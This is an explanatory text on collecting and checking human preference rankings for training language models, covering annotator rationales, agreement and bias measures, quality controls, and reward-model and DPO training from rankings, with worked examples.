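Nearly a third of the HelpSteer3 rationales contain a keyword for length, although the guidelines say that length should rarely affect the ranking. This isn't clear evidence that annotators ignored the rule, because the keywords include "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive", which an annotator might use to say that a response is complete.

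The counts are rough in other ways. In their own analysis of HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found correctness words in only 12.9% of the justifications they examined, but the same word list later gave 67.7%. They also had a language model classify the justifications, and it found that 61.4% discussed correctness, so the later count seems closer to the truth. For coherence, the model's figure was 30.3%, compared with 66.5% from the keyword search. The keyword search probably overstates how much coherence mattered, because its keywords for coherence include "list" and "format", which often just describe what the user asked for.

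The same model classified only 5.9% of the justifications as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% as discussing whether a response agreed with the user or matched the user's style. Earlier research had found that such qualities substantially influence people's judgements. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But style can sway people without their realising it, as the position of the stockings did, and counting the reasons they write down can't rule this out.

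### Which rationales people prefer

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied which qualities of rationales predict people's preferences. The rationales were models' step-by-step answers to mathematical and logical questions, taken from two public collections of human preferences. One collection supplied 1,367 questions and the other 80.

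Three language models scored the rationales on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored a random sample. Li and colleagues then used these scores to train a program to predict which rationale people had preferred, and measured how much each quality contributed to the prediction. Correctness, completeness and plausibility (whether a rationale sounds believable, even if it is false) were among the strongest predictors overall.

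The results varied with the scorer. Plausibility was among the five strongest predictors for all three models on the larger collection, but for only one on the smaller. When the researchers scored the smaller collection themselves, plausibility was not in the top five. The models also made mistakes. In one case, GPT-4o gave a perfect correctness score to a solution with a wrong final answer.

The study doesn't cover the reasons annotators write for a ranking, so it offers only indirect guidance. Correctness and completeness are sensible goals for those reasons too, but a reviewer may accept a rationale merely because it sounds plausible. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) points to the same risk. It found that rationales written by language models changed how plausible people found an answer, even though every participant had at least an undergraduate degree. A reviewer should therefore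 check at least the deciding fact. In the strong rationale for C over B, that takes one division.

### Whether giving reasons improves the labels

These studies don't establish that people choose more carefully when they have to explain their choices, though it seems plausible. Both HelpSteer projects asked every annotator for reasons, so there is no comparison group that chose without giving them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected justifications to make the data easier to interpret, and did not claim that writing them improved the choices. Their annotators agreed only moderately until the researchers removed outlying judgements, so giving reasons was not enough to produce strong agreement.

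Wu suggests that writing a justification may make people engage more deeply with a response and notice a problem, but that it may also make them feel obliged to produce an answer, so they defend whatever response they are shown. The experiment can't separate these effects, because participants had to write a justification after every swap.

Reasons can at least help a project filter out poor work. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowdworkers gave each example one of two labels, stated their confidence and wrote a short explanation. The researchers read every submission and rejected 1,163 of 2,363 (49.2%). The main grounds included explanations with no meaningful content and obvious copying. Much of this work would have been harder to identify without the explanations. But this doesn't show that writing explanations improves a careful person's labels.

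A direct test would give the same responses to two randomly chosen groups of annotators and ask only one group for reasons. The lunch responses would suit this test well because anyone who divides the bill can see that B has the wrong share. The researchers would compare how often each group ranked C above B and how long each group took. If the group that wrote reasons was only slightly more accurate but took twice as long, the project might do better to pay for a second annotator.

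## Checking rankings and finding careless or biased work

The HelpSteer projects had three to five people judge each task independently. With only one ranking, an engineer can't easily tell careful work from careless work. Suppose an annotator ranks the four lunch responses A, C, B, D, and a colleague ranks them A, B, C, D. The two orders differ only on the hardest comparison, between C's excess length and B's wrong share.

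### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order. The annotator and the colleague agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Two people ranking at random would agree on half the pairs on average, so 83% is weaker agreement than it seems.

Kendall's tau allows for this by subtracting the pairs on which they disagree:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs agreed} - \text{pairs disagreed}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

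Identical orders give a tau of 1, reversed orders give −1, and random orders average 0. Tau counts every pair equally, so if the colleague had swapped B and D instead of B and C, tau would still be 0.67, even though B is only slightly better than D.

Weighted Cohen's kappa also takes preference strength into account. The HelpSteer projects record each verdict as a number from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. Suppose the annotator and the colleague each compare two responses to four prompts:

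| Prompt | Annotator | Colleague | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 9 |

The average squared difference is 2.75. To find what chance would produce, we compare each of the annotator's four verdicts with each of the colleague's four, which gives an average of 7.5. Then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed average}}{\text{average expected by chance}} = 1 - \frac{2.75}{7.5} \approx 0.63$$

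Squaring makes large conflicts count far more than small ones, so most of the disagreement comes from prompt 4, where the two people chose different winners. Without that prompt, kappa rises to 0.91, even though neither person has become more careful.

### Why the published figures don't compare

The labelers who ranked responses for InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A held-out group, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. They hadn't taken the screening test, so stricter selection can't explain their higher agreement. High agreement doesn't prove that the work is good, since two labelers who always pick the longer response would agree perfectly.

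HelpSteer3's weighted kappa of 0.890 can't be compared directly with the 72.6% figure, which is the share of choices that matched. Weighted kappa measures agreement on how strongly annotators preferred one response, corrected for chance. Wang and colleagues also removed much of the disagreement before calculating it. For each sample, they kept the three verdicts closest to each other, and they dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart. They credit this filtering for part of the high agreement, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

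The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset shows how much such filtering can contribute, because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues published the figures before and after it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, also calculated kappa for two datasets with all the disagreements left in:

| Data | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| MultiPref, all annotations | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations | 0.389 |
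| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, closest three verdicts, without the widest disagreements | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, also without samples that average to no preference | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | 0.890 |

Even the unfiltered figures measure slightly different things. Zhang and colleagues derived the HelpSteer2 preferences from gaps between helpfulness scores, while annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose between the responses directly.

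### Whether to discard disagreement

Suppose five annotators give one pair the verdicts −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The closest three are 1, 2 and 3, so under the HelpSteer3 rule the sample stays in the dataset as "Response 2 is better". An engineer who sees only that label won't know that two of the five people chose Response 1.

If those two people overlooked a wrong share in Response 1, the filter has improved the data. Wang and colleagues argue that large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. In either case, a single label would be a poor guide for training.

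The objection is that people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, there were significant preferences on both sides. The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. These were among the most common:

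| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses are 356 and 53 words long, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

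This is a good reason to keep many disagreements, but not all of them. Up to a quarter of the divided pairs involved errors, which the dissenting annotator may have missed. The researchers also had to judge the causes of disagreement themselves, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, instead of forcing a choice between them. Three people judged each prompt. More than one response can be right. For example, Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both years are defensible answers to a question about Malaysia's independence. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, which a dataset that recorded only one winner would hide.

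The 79% figure shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but not that they disagree for cultural reasons. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written justifications are better evidence of cultural disagreement, and Chua and colleagues trace some of them to local or cultural viewpoints.

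Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some verdicts may not reflect any real preference. They suggest checking whether people give the same answer when a project repeats a task later, rewords it or changes the order of the responses. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of filter can therefore change the labels substantially, though this doesn't prove that the remaining verdicts are better.

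Their filter removes people who contradict themselves, while the HelpSteer filter removes verdicts that differ from other people's. An annotator who consistently applies an unusual view, or misunderstands the task in the same way every time, would pass a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the task won't expose this difference, but a rubric that defines the word can prevent it.

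A more cautious approach is to remove only contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out samples whose quality labels contradict the stated preference, such as when the preferred response is labeled lower than the rejected one. If one annotator labels a pair "good" and "normal" and another labels it "good" and "bad", both sets of labels stay, because the annotators agree on which response is better and differ only on how much better it is. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares several ways of combining verdicts and warns that majority votes and averages can erase minority views.

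Rationales can help a project decide which disagreements to keep, because they can distinguish cases that a filter based only on the numbers would treat the same way. Suppose the colleague who ranked B above C wrote, "B is shorter, and its figures are correct." B has a wrong figure, so the project should correct the ranking. If the colleague instead wrote, "B has the wrong share, but C is over the word limit that the user set," they saw both faults and weighed them differently. The project may still prefer C, but it has learned that the guidelines should explain how to weigh a word limit against a wrong figure.

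### Biases that annotators share

Measures of agreement can't reveal a bias that all the annotators have. A project has to test for it by changing one feature of the responses or the task:

| Bias towards | Test | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | Count how often the longer response wins when both are equally correct | Give credit for needed information, not length, and prefer the shorter response in a tie |
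| One position on the screen | Show the same pair in both orders to different people | Randomise the order |
| A confident or polished style | Rewrite a response in another style without changing its facts | Check the facts before giving an overall score |
| Agreement with the user | Add a mistaken opinion to the prompt and see whether the preferred response changes | Work out the answer before reading the user's opinion |

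A longer response may be better because it contains more of what the user needs, so the test compares only responses that are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found annotators as a group tend to favour long responses, but they also found that individuals often disagree about length. A group average could therefore hide two opposite habits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends controlling for length in evaluations and labelling style separately.

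In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second response in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read most recently, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Only the recency explanation would be a bias. In HelpSteer3, the average verdict was −0.003, so there was almost no overall preference for either position. Randomising the order prevents an individual's preference for one position from consistently helping one model, though the individual may still have that preference.

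In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, quality scores rose with assertiveness, but better responses may also sound more assertive. A stricter test of the effect of style would keep the facts the same, for instance by adding "There is no doubt that" to lunch response B without changing its wrong share.

A project could measure the bias towards agreeing with the user by showing half the annotators a conversation in which the user objects, "Surely it's £8.50 each?", and the other half the same conversation without the objection. Both groups would choose between a response that keeps the share at £9.35 and one that changes it to £8.50. If 5% of annotators choose £8.50 without the objection and 20% choose it with the objection, the effect is 15 percentage points. Reading the rationales wouldn't give this figure, because annotators may not realise the objection influenced them.

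### Habits of two vendors

Annotators who work for the same company may also develop shared habits. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators gave firmer verdicts than Translated's. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to either Scale AI's training or easier prompts at Translated.

Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI's annotators don't always judge firmly, since their verdicts in HelpSteer2-Preference cluster around no preference. The source of the prompts can't be the whole explanation either. Translated's prompts and HelpSteer3's code prompts both came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared, yet Scale AI's annotators judged the code responses firmly. Giving both companies the same prompts and responses would be a better test.

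Weighted kappa was also slightly lower for Translated's part of the data, at 0.857 compared with 0.894 to 0.897 for Scale AI's. Translated's annotators may have been just as careful, though. When verdicts cluster near the middle, chance alone produces smaller differences, so the same amount of disagreement lowers kappa more.

### Controls from recruitment to final review

**Screening tests** come before any paid production work. The InstructGPT team had candidates flag sensitive texts and rank model responses, then compared their answers with the researchers' own. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech for, and wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the team scored from 1 to 7. The team looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and an average writing score of 6. But such a test may select people who share the researchers' tastes,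 especially if it contains many close comparisons.

**Training tasks** teach annotators how to apply the guidelines. The first HelpSteer project gave people a training course and preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join. Feedback on these tasks should explain the method as well as the right verdict. A trainee who ranks lunch response B above C needs to learn to multiply the share by 12 and compare the result with the bill.

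**Hidden tasks with known answers** then check whether people stay careful. The comparison between B and C would work well if the guidelines state that a wrong amount outweighs a small breach of a word limit. A choice between two poems would be unsuitable because a careful annotator with different taste could fail it.

The number of hidden tasks matters. Suppose one annotator guesses every time and another, who is careful, gets 95% of the hidden tasks right. Their chances of passing are:

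| Required result | Annotator who guesses | Careful annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 77% |
| At least 4 out of 5 | 19% | 98% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 5% | 99% |

Requiring a perfect score on five tasks would exclude almost a quarter of careful people. Ten tasks with two mistakes allowed separate careful people from careless ones much better. Spreading the tasks over the whole project also helps detect drift, a gradual change in how someone judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for drift.

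**Second review** means that another person checks finished work. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at Meta. Auditors, who are experienced annotators with extra training and usually higher pay, grade the work against a quality rubric. If the score is below a threshold, the system marks the work "REDO", returns it to the annotator with feedback and keeps it out of the training data.

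One version of the score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i \frac{g_i}{G_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion, $g_i$ is the grade and $G_i$ is the highest possible grade. In the paper's example, an auditor gives 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 out of 5 for truthfulness and 5 out of 5 for harmlessness. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, the total is 70%. If the threshold were 65%, this work would pass despite its poor grade for truthfulness, so a project that cares about accuracy should also set a minimum for that criterion.

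Auditors make mistakes too. In one of Meta's experiments, researchers checked the auditors' grades and found more than 90% of them accurate. These auditors graded written answers to questions about images, so the result may not apply to rankings.

**Adjudication** settles disagreements that remain after review. An experienced person reads the responses and both rationales, checks the disputed fact and decides. The HelpSteer projects instead averaged the three closest verdicts, which is cheaper but can fail when most annotators miss a subtle error. If three annotators overlook B's wrong share and two notice it, the three can determine the label. An adjudicator who reads the rationales would see that two people had mentioned £9.00 and could check it. The project should also keep the original verdicts so that engineers can see where people disagreed.

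**Reviewing the rationale** can reveal faults that checking only the order would miss, such as a right verdict supported by a false reason. The reviewer checks the fact that decided the ranking, then reads several of the annotator's other rationales. If they all praise a response as "clear, accurate and well structured" without citing a fact, the annotator may not be reading the responses.

### Annotators who use chatbots

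The HelpSteer3 guidelines prohibited copying AI-generated content, and both vendors took measures to stop annotators from using language models. An annotator who lets a chatbot choose the better response passes off the chatbot's choice as a human preference, and the reward model then learns from that choice even when it is wrong.

Chatbot use can also defeat the other controls. A chatbot can easily write a grammatical rationale of the right length with a plausible reason. A very high kappa can be a warning sign, because annotators who consult the same chatbot may all make the same mistake, which would raise their agreement.

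It's hard to say how common this is. Obvious copying was one reason for the many rejected submissions in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, but the rejection rate covers every reason, so it doesn't measure chatbot use.

Annotators who rewrite a chatbot's text can still repeat its errors. In an experiment at Meta, ten annotators answered questions about images with help from a model, and ten answered the same questions without it. The first group was told to use the model's text only as a starting point and not to copy it. Their answers were 39% longer and took 23% more time, and some included details that the model had invented.

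Auditors compared the answers in pairs without knowing which had involved the model. Overall, they rated assisted and unassisted answers about equally on honesty, which here meant accuracy. But on questions about what was happening in a scene, they judged the unassisted answer more honest in 46.7% of comparisons and the assisted one in 13.3%. On questions about text in an image, they favored the assisted answer in 31.1% of comparisons and the unassisted one in 13.3%. The annotators were using the tool for the first time, so they might have become faster with practice.

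Even an annotator who writes every word may change their mind after reading a chatbot's argument. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible answers to common-sense questions were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw an argument written by GPT-4o for or against the answer, and the researchers compared their ratings with earlier ones made without any argument. The changes in the average rating on the two sets of questions were:

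| Argument shown | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering their average rating by more than a point. Even arguments in favour of correct answers lowered their ratings. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious can make people doubt it. Showing both sides didn't restore the original ratings.

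These were common-sense questions, and almost any answer to such a question is possible in some unusual circumstance. The effect might be smaller when an annotator can check the answer with arithmetic, such as dividing a bill. It could matter more when there is no simple check, as when comparing the tone of two messages.

A project should be careful about accusing people of using a chatbot. Fluent prose proves little, because the guidelines ask for complete sentences without errors. Better evidence would be several annotators submitting nearly identical rationales, or an annotator being unable to explain the calculation in their own rationale. Hidden tasks that popular chatbots get wrong can also help, if careful people get them right.

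### Time limits and pay

Even a conscientious annotator needs enough time to read. An average HelpSteer3 sample has 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of 1,695 characters each. That is roughly 1,000 English words, which take about four minutes to read. The annotator must then check facts, score both responses and write at least 110 words of explanation. A three-minute limit, like the one for each answer in Wen and colleagues' experiment, would be too short for the reading alone.

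Projects can use the same estimate to find careless work. Someone who regularly finishes such tasks in two minutes is probably not reading everything. But if the deadline is too short, the project is at fault. Many of the workers Dzieza interviewed described shrinking time limits, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages snap judgements.

The HelpSteer3 paper describes both vendors' policies. Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and lists the pay on its platform. It has a hotline for concerns and specialists who review pay disputes. Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, and the company has measures against overwork, unpaid searching for tasks and excessive competition. The paper doesn't give an hourly rate or a time limit for either vendor, so it doesn't address the workers' complaints about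 deadlines, though those complaints may concern other projects.

Low pay doesn't always lead to poor work, and the gap between Outlier's rates for American doctors and for work in Tagalog doesn't show which group is more careful. How a project pays probably matters too. If it pays a fixed amount per task, an annotator who spends ten minutes checking a source earns less per hour than one who guesses.

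In HelpSteer2-Preference, some annotators skipped tasks they couldn't rate effectively, which is one reason a small proportion of samples had fewer than three usable verdicts. Those missing verdicts are better than guesses, but a project that pays nothing for skipped tasks gives annotators a reason to guess.

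## How an order becomes training data

Engineers usually train a reward model on the preference pairs in a ranking. The lunch order A, C, B, D gives six pairs: A over C, A over B, A over D, C over B, C over D and B over D.

### The Bradley-Terry model and InstructGPT's loss

Training needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

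$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response ("w" for winner), $y_l$ is the other response, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to that prompt. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used

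$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where

- $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, so $r_\theta$ is the score it currently gives
- $K$ is the number of responses in the ranking, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs
- $D$ is the set of human comparisons, and $E$ means the average over them
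- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

A pair's loss is close to 0 if the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability near 1, and 0.69 if it gives both responses an equal probability. The loss keeps growing as the model gives a higher probability to the response the annotator ranked lower. Dividing each ranking's total loss by its number of pairs keeps a ranking of nine responses, which has 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, which has six.

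Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives A a score of 2.0, C 1.0, B 0.5 and D −1.0. The six pairs then look like this:

| Pair | Score gap | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A over D | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C over B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| C over D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

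The mean loss is about 0.23. Ranking C over B contributes roughly a third of the total because their scores are close, so the model gives C only a 62% chance of winning. Ranking A over D contributes almost nothing because the model already scores A far above D.

### What a mislabelled pair does

The gradient of the loss shows which way to move each score and how strongly. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the pair's probability in the table. The strength is 0.38 for C over B and only 0.05 for A over D. Adding up all six pairs gives a net push of +0.50 on A, +0.23 on C, −0.38 on B and −0.35 on D. B gets a slightly stronger downward push than D, although D is worse, because B's score is still too close to C's.

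If the annotator reverses a pair by mistake, the push changes direction and its strength becomes $p$. A label of B over C would push B up and C down with a strength of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for the correct label, so the total push on C would now be downward. A label of D over A would have a strength of 0.95, about 20 times that of the correct label. The reward model therefore learns most from labels to which it assigned a low probability, including mistaken ones.

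Many correct labels can outweigh a few wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the labels for similar pairs is wrong, the pushes balance when the score gap is

$$\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Scattered mistakes mostly shrink the gap, which settles at 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong and at 0.85 when 30% are wrong. A mistake that most annotators make reverses the preference. If 60% of annotators overlook B's wrong share, the gap is −0.41 and the reward model prefers B.

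### Keeping a ranking together

Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so pairs from the same ranking came up at different points in training. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones.

In a ranking of $K$ responses, each response appears in $K-1$ pairs. If the pairs are shuffled, a response from a ranking of nine could take part in eight separate updates during one pass. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model tended to overfit if it was trained on the same data more than once, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect as repeating the data.

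They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single batch element, so that the model processed them together before an update. For the lunch prompt, the reward model would score A, B, C and D once each, calculate the loss for all six pairs from those four scores, and update its parameters once. Overfitting stopped, and accuracy on new comparisons improved a lot. The method also saves computing time, because a ranking of nine responses needs only nine scores to cover all 36 pairs.

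An engineer who receives only a list of pairs can't tell which ranking each pair came from, so the record should include an identifier for that ranking.

### Using the whole order

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole orders. As *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, explains, it treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person repeatedly picks the best remaining item. If $y_1$ is the response in first place and $y_K$ the one in last place, then

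$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With the same scores as before, the probability is 0.61 for picking A from all four responses, 0.57 for then picking C from the remaining three, and 0.82 for then picking B over D. Multiplying these gives about 0.29 for the order A, C, B, D. The order A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.19, and each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of about 0.04 if all were equally likely. Training on whole orders makes the annotator's order as probable as possible. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

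Multiplying the probabilities of the six pairs gives 0.26 instead of 0.29. That calculation treats the pairs as unrelated judgements, which could come out in 64 ways. Forty of those contain a cycle, so no ranking can produce them. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* similarly says that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but loses the joint structure.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that both the pairwise and whole-order methods approach the true scores as the number of rankings grows. InstructGPT's use of pairs was therefore sound, but with enough data the whole-order method has a smaller error. They confirmed this in a simulation with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items, where whole orders had a larger advantage for nine items.

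Their result depends on assumptions that real annotators may not meet. The simulated rankings followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and the true score was a simple weighted sum of known features. A person who ranks nine responses may get tired or change standards halfway through, and the whole-order method has no special protection against that. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the ranking itself as uncertain and optimizing for the worst case, which is the exact reverse of the order implied by the model's scores.

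### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy model on preference pairs without first training a reward model. It starts from the aim of ordinary RLHF, which is to get high rewards while staying close to the reference model, the model as it was before this stage. RLHF therefore subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

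The penalty matters because a reward model can overrate unfamiliar kinds of response. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest predicted score gives poor results no matter how much data there is, while a method that lowers the scores of rarely seen responses succeeds.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, show how DPO follows from this aim. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ for a given reward satisfies

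$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ is very hard to calculate, because it adds up all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for one pair, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy model in training:

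$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

For the pair C over B, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69, because the policy model is initially identical to the reference model. If training makes C twice as likely as before and B half as likely, the gap becomes 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach the gap of 0.5 from the earlier example, the probability of C relative to B has to grow by a factor of about 148. Small changes to the probability of each word can produce this factor, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

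DPO is simpler and takes less compute than training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. But its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so the loss can fall even if C becomes less likely, as long as B's likelihood falls even more. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes a method that adds a term to make the correct response itself more likely.

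Researchers disagree about whether DPO works as well as ordinary RLHF. Tang and Feng describe the results as comparable. Wang and colleagues chose a reinforcement learning method for HelpSteer3 because it had substantially outperformed DPO in their team's earlier experiments with similar data. With a reward model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3, that method raised the policy model's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

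### When whole orders beat pairs

DPO also works with whole orders, because the same substitution fits into the Plackett-Luce formula. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared the two versions using rankings of five responses and the same number of training steps. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones, to measure how closely each trained model's order matched the target.

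Training on whole orders worked slightly better than training on pairs for all three models tested. The correlation rose from 0.100 to 0.113 on the smallest model and by about 0.005 on each of the others. Since each ranking of five contains ten pairs, the pairwise version may also have needed more steps to cover the same data.

A reward model produced the rankings in this experiment, and the researchers kept only those with clear gaps between neighbouring responses. A human ranking with close pairs, such as B and D, could give a different result. In the RESCUE experiments, leaving close pairs undecided worked better than training on full orders.

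The way in which a method uses the order can matter more than whether it uses the whole order. Haldar and colleagues' own method treats each response partly as a good example and partly as a bad one, depending on its rank. With four responses, their weights would be:

| Response | Share of the good examples | Share of the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% |
| C | 33% | 8% |
| B | 17% | 28% |
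| D | 0% | 64% |

On the smallest model, the two main versions of this method reached correlations of 0.149 and 0.165. The researchers also had a language model compare responses from four models before and after training. Models trained with the Plackett-Luce version of DPO won between 48.6% and 68.9% of comparisons, so one did slightly worse than before training. Models trained with one version of the researchers' own method won between 55.3% and 94.8%.

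Tang and Feng also got strong results from a choice model that uses only positions in the ranking, not the size of the score gaps. For a ranking of four responses, switching from pairs to Plackett-Luce would probably help only a little. The switch becomes more attractive with longer lists, as long as annotators can rank them reliably.

### Which pairs to use

An engineer who trains on pairs doesn't have to use all of them. For the lunch ranking, the main choices are:

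| Choice | Pairs | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | The label is very likely to be right | Leaves out C and B altogether |
| Neighbours | A over C, C over B, B over D | Includes the hardest judgements | Includes the labels most likely to be wrong |
| All pairs | All six | Uses every result in the ranking | Takes more computing, and the pairs overlap |

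Pairing the best response with the worst is common in DPO. For the Japanese language models described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers generated four responses to each prompt and had another model score them. They used the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. They dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to prefer a certain length. This filter would probably remove the pair C over B, because C has 68 words and B has 27, and the training data would then lose the comparison between a wrong share and a long message.

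Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the choice of pairs more thoroughly. They generated up to 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO. When they always paired the best response with the worst, generating more responses did not consistently improve the results and often made them worse.

Xiao and colleagues then picked seven points in the range of scores and trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. Training usually worked best when the losing response scored about two standard deviations below the average, rather than the lowest score. When the winning response was two standard deviations above the average, one model won 48.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, about 3 percentage points more than with the usual method. It won only 34.63% when both responses came from the top of the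 range. Training on the best and worst responses gave the lowest loss but not the best model, which they see as a possible sign of overfitting.

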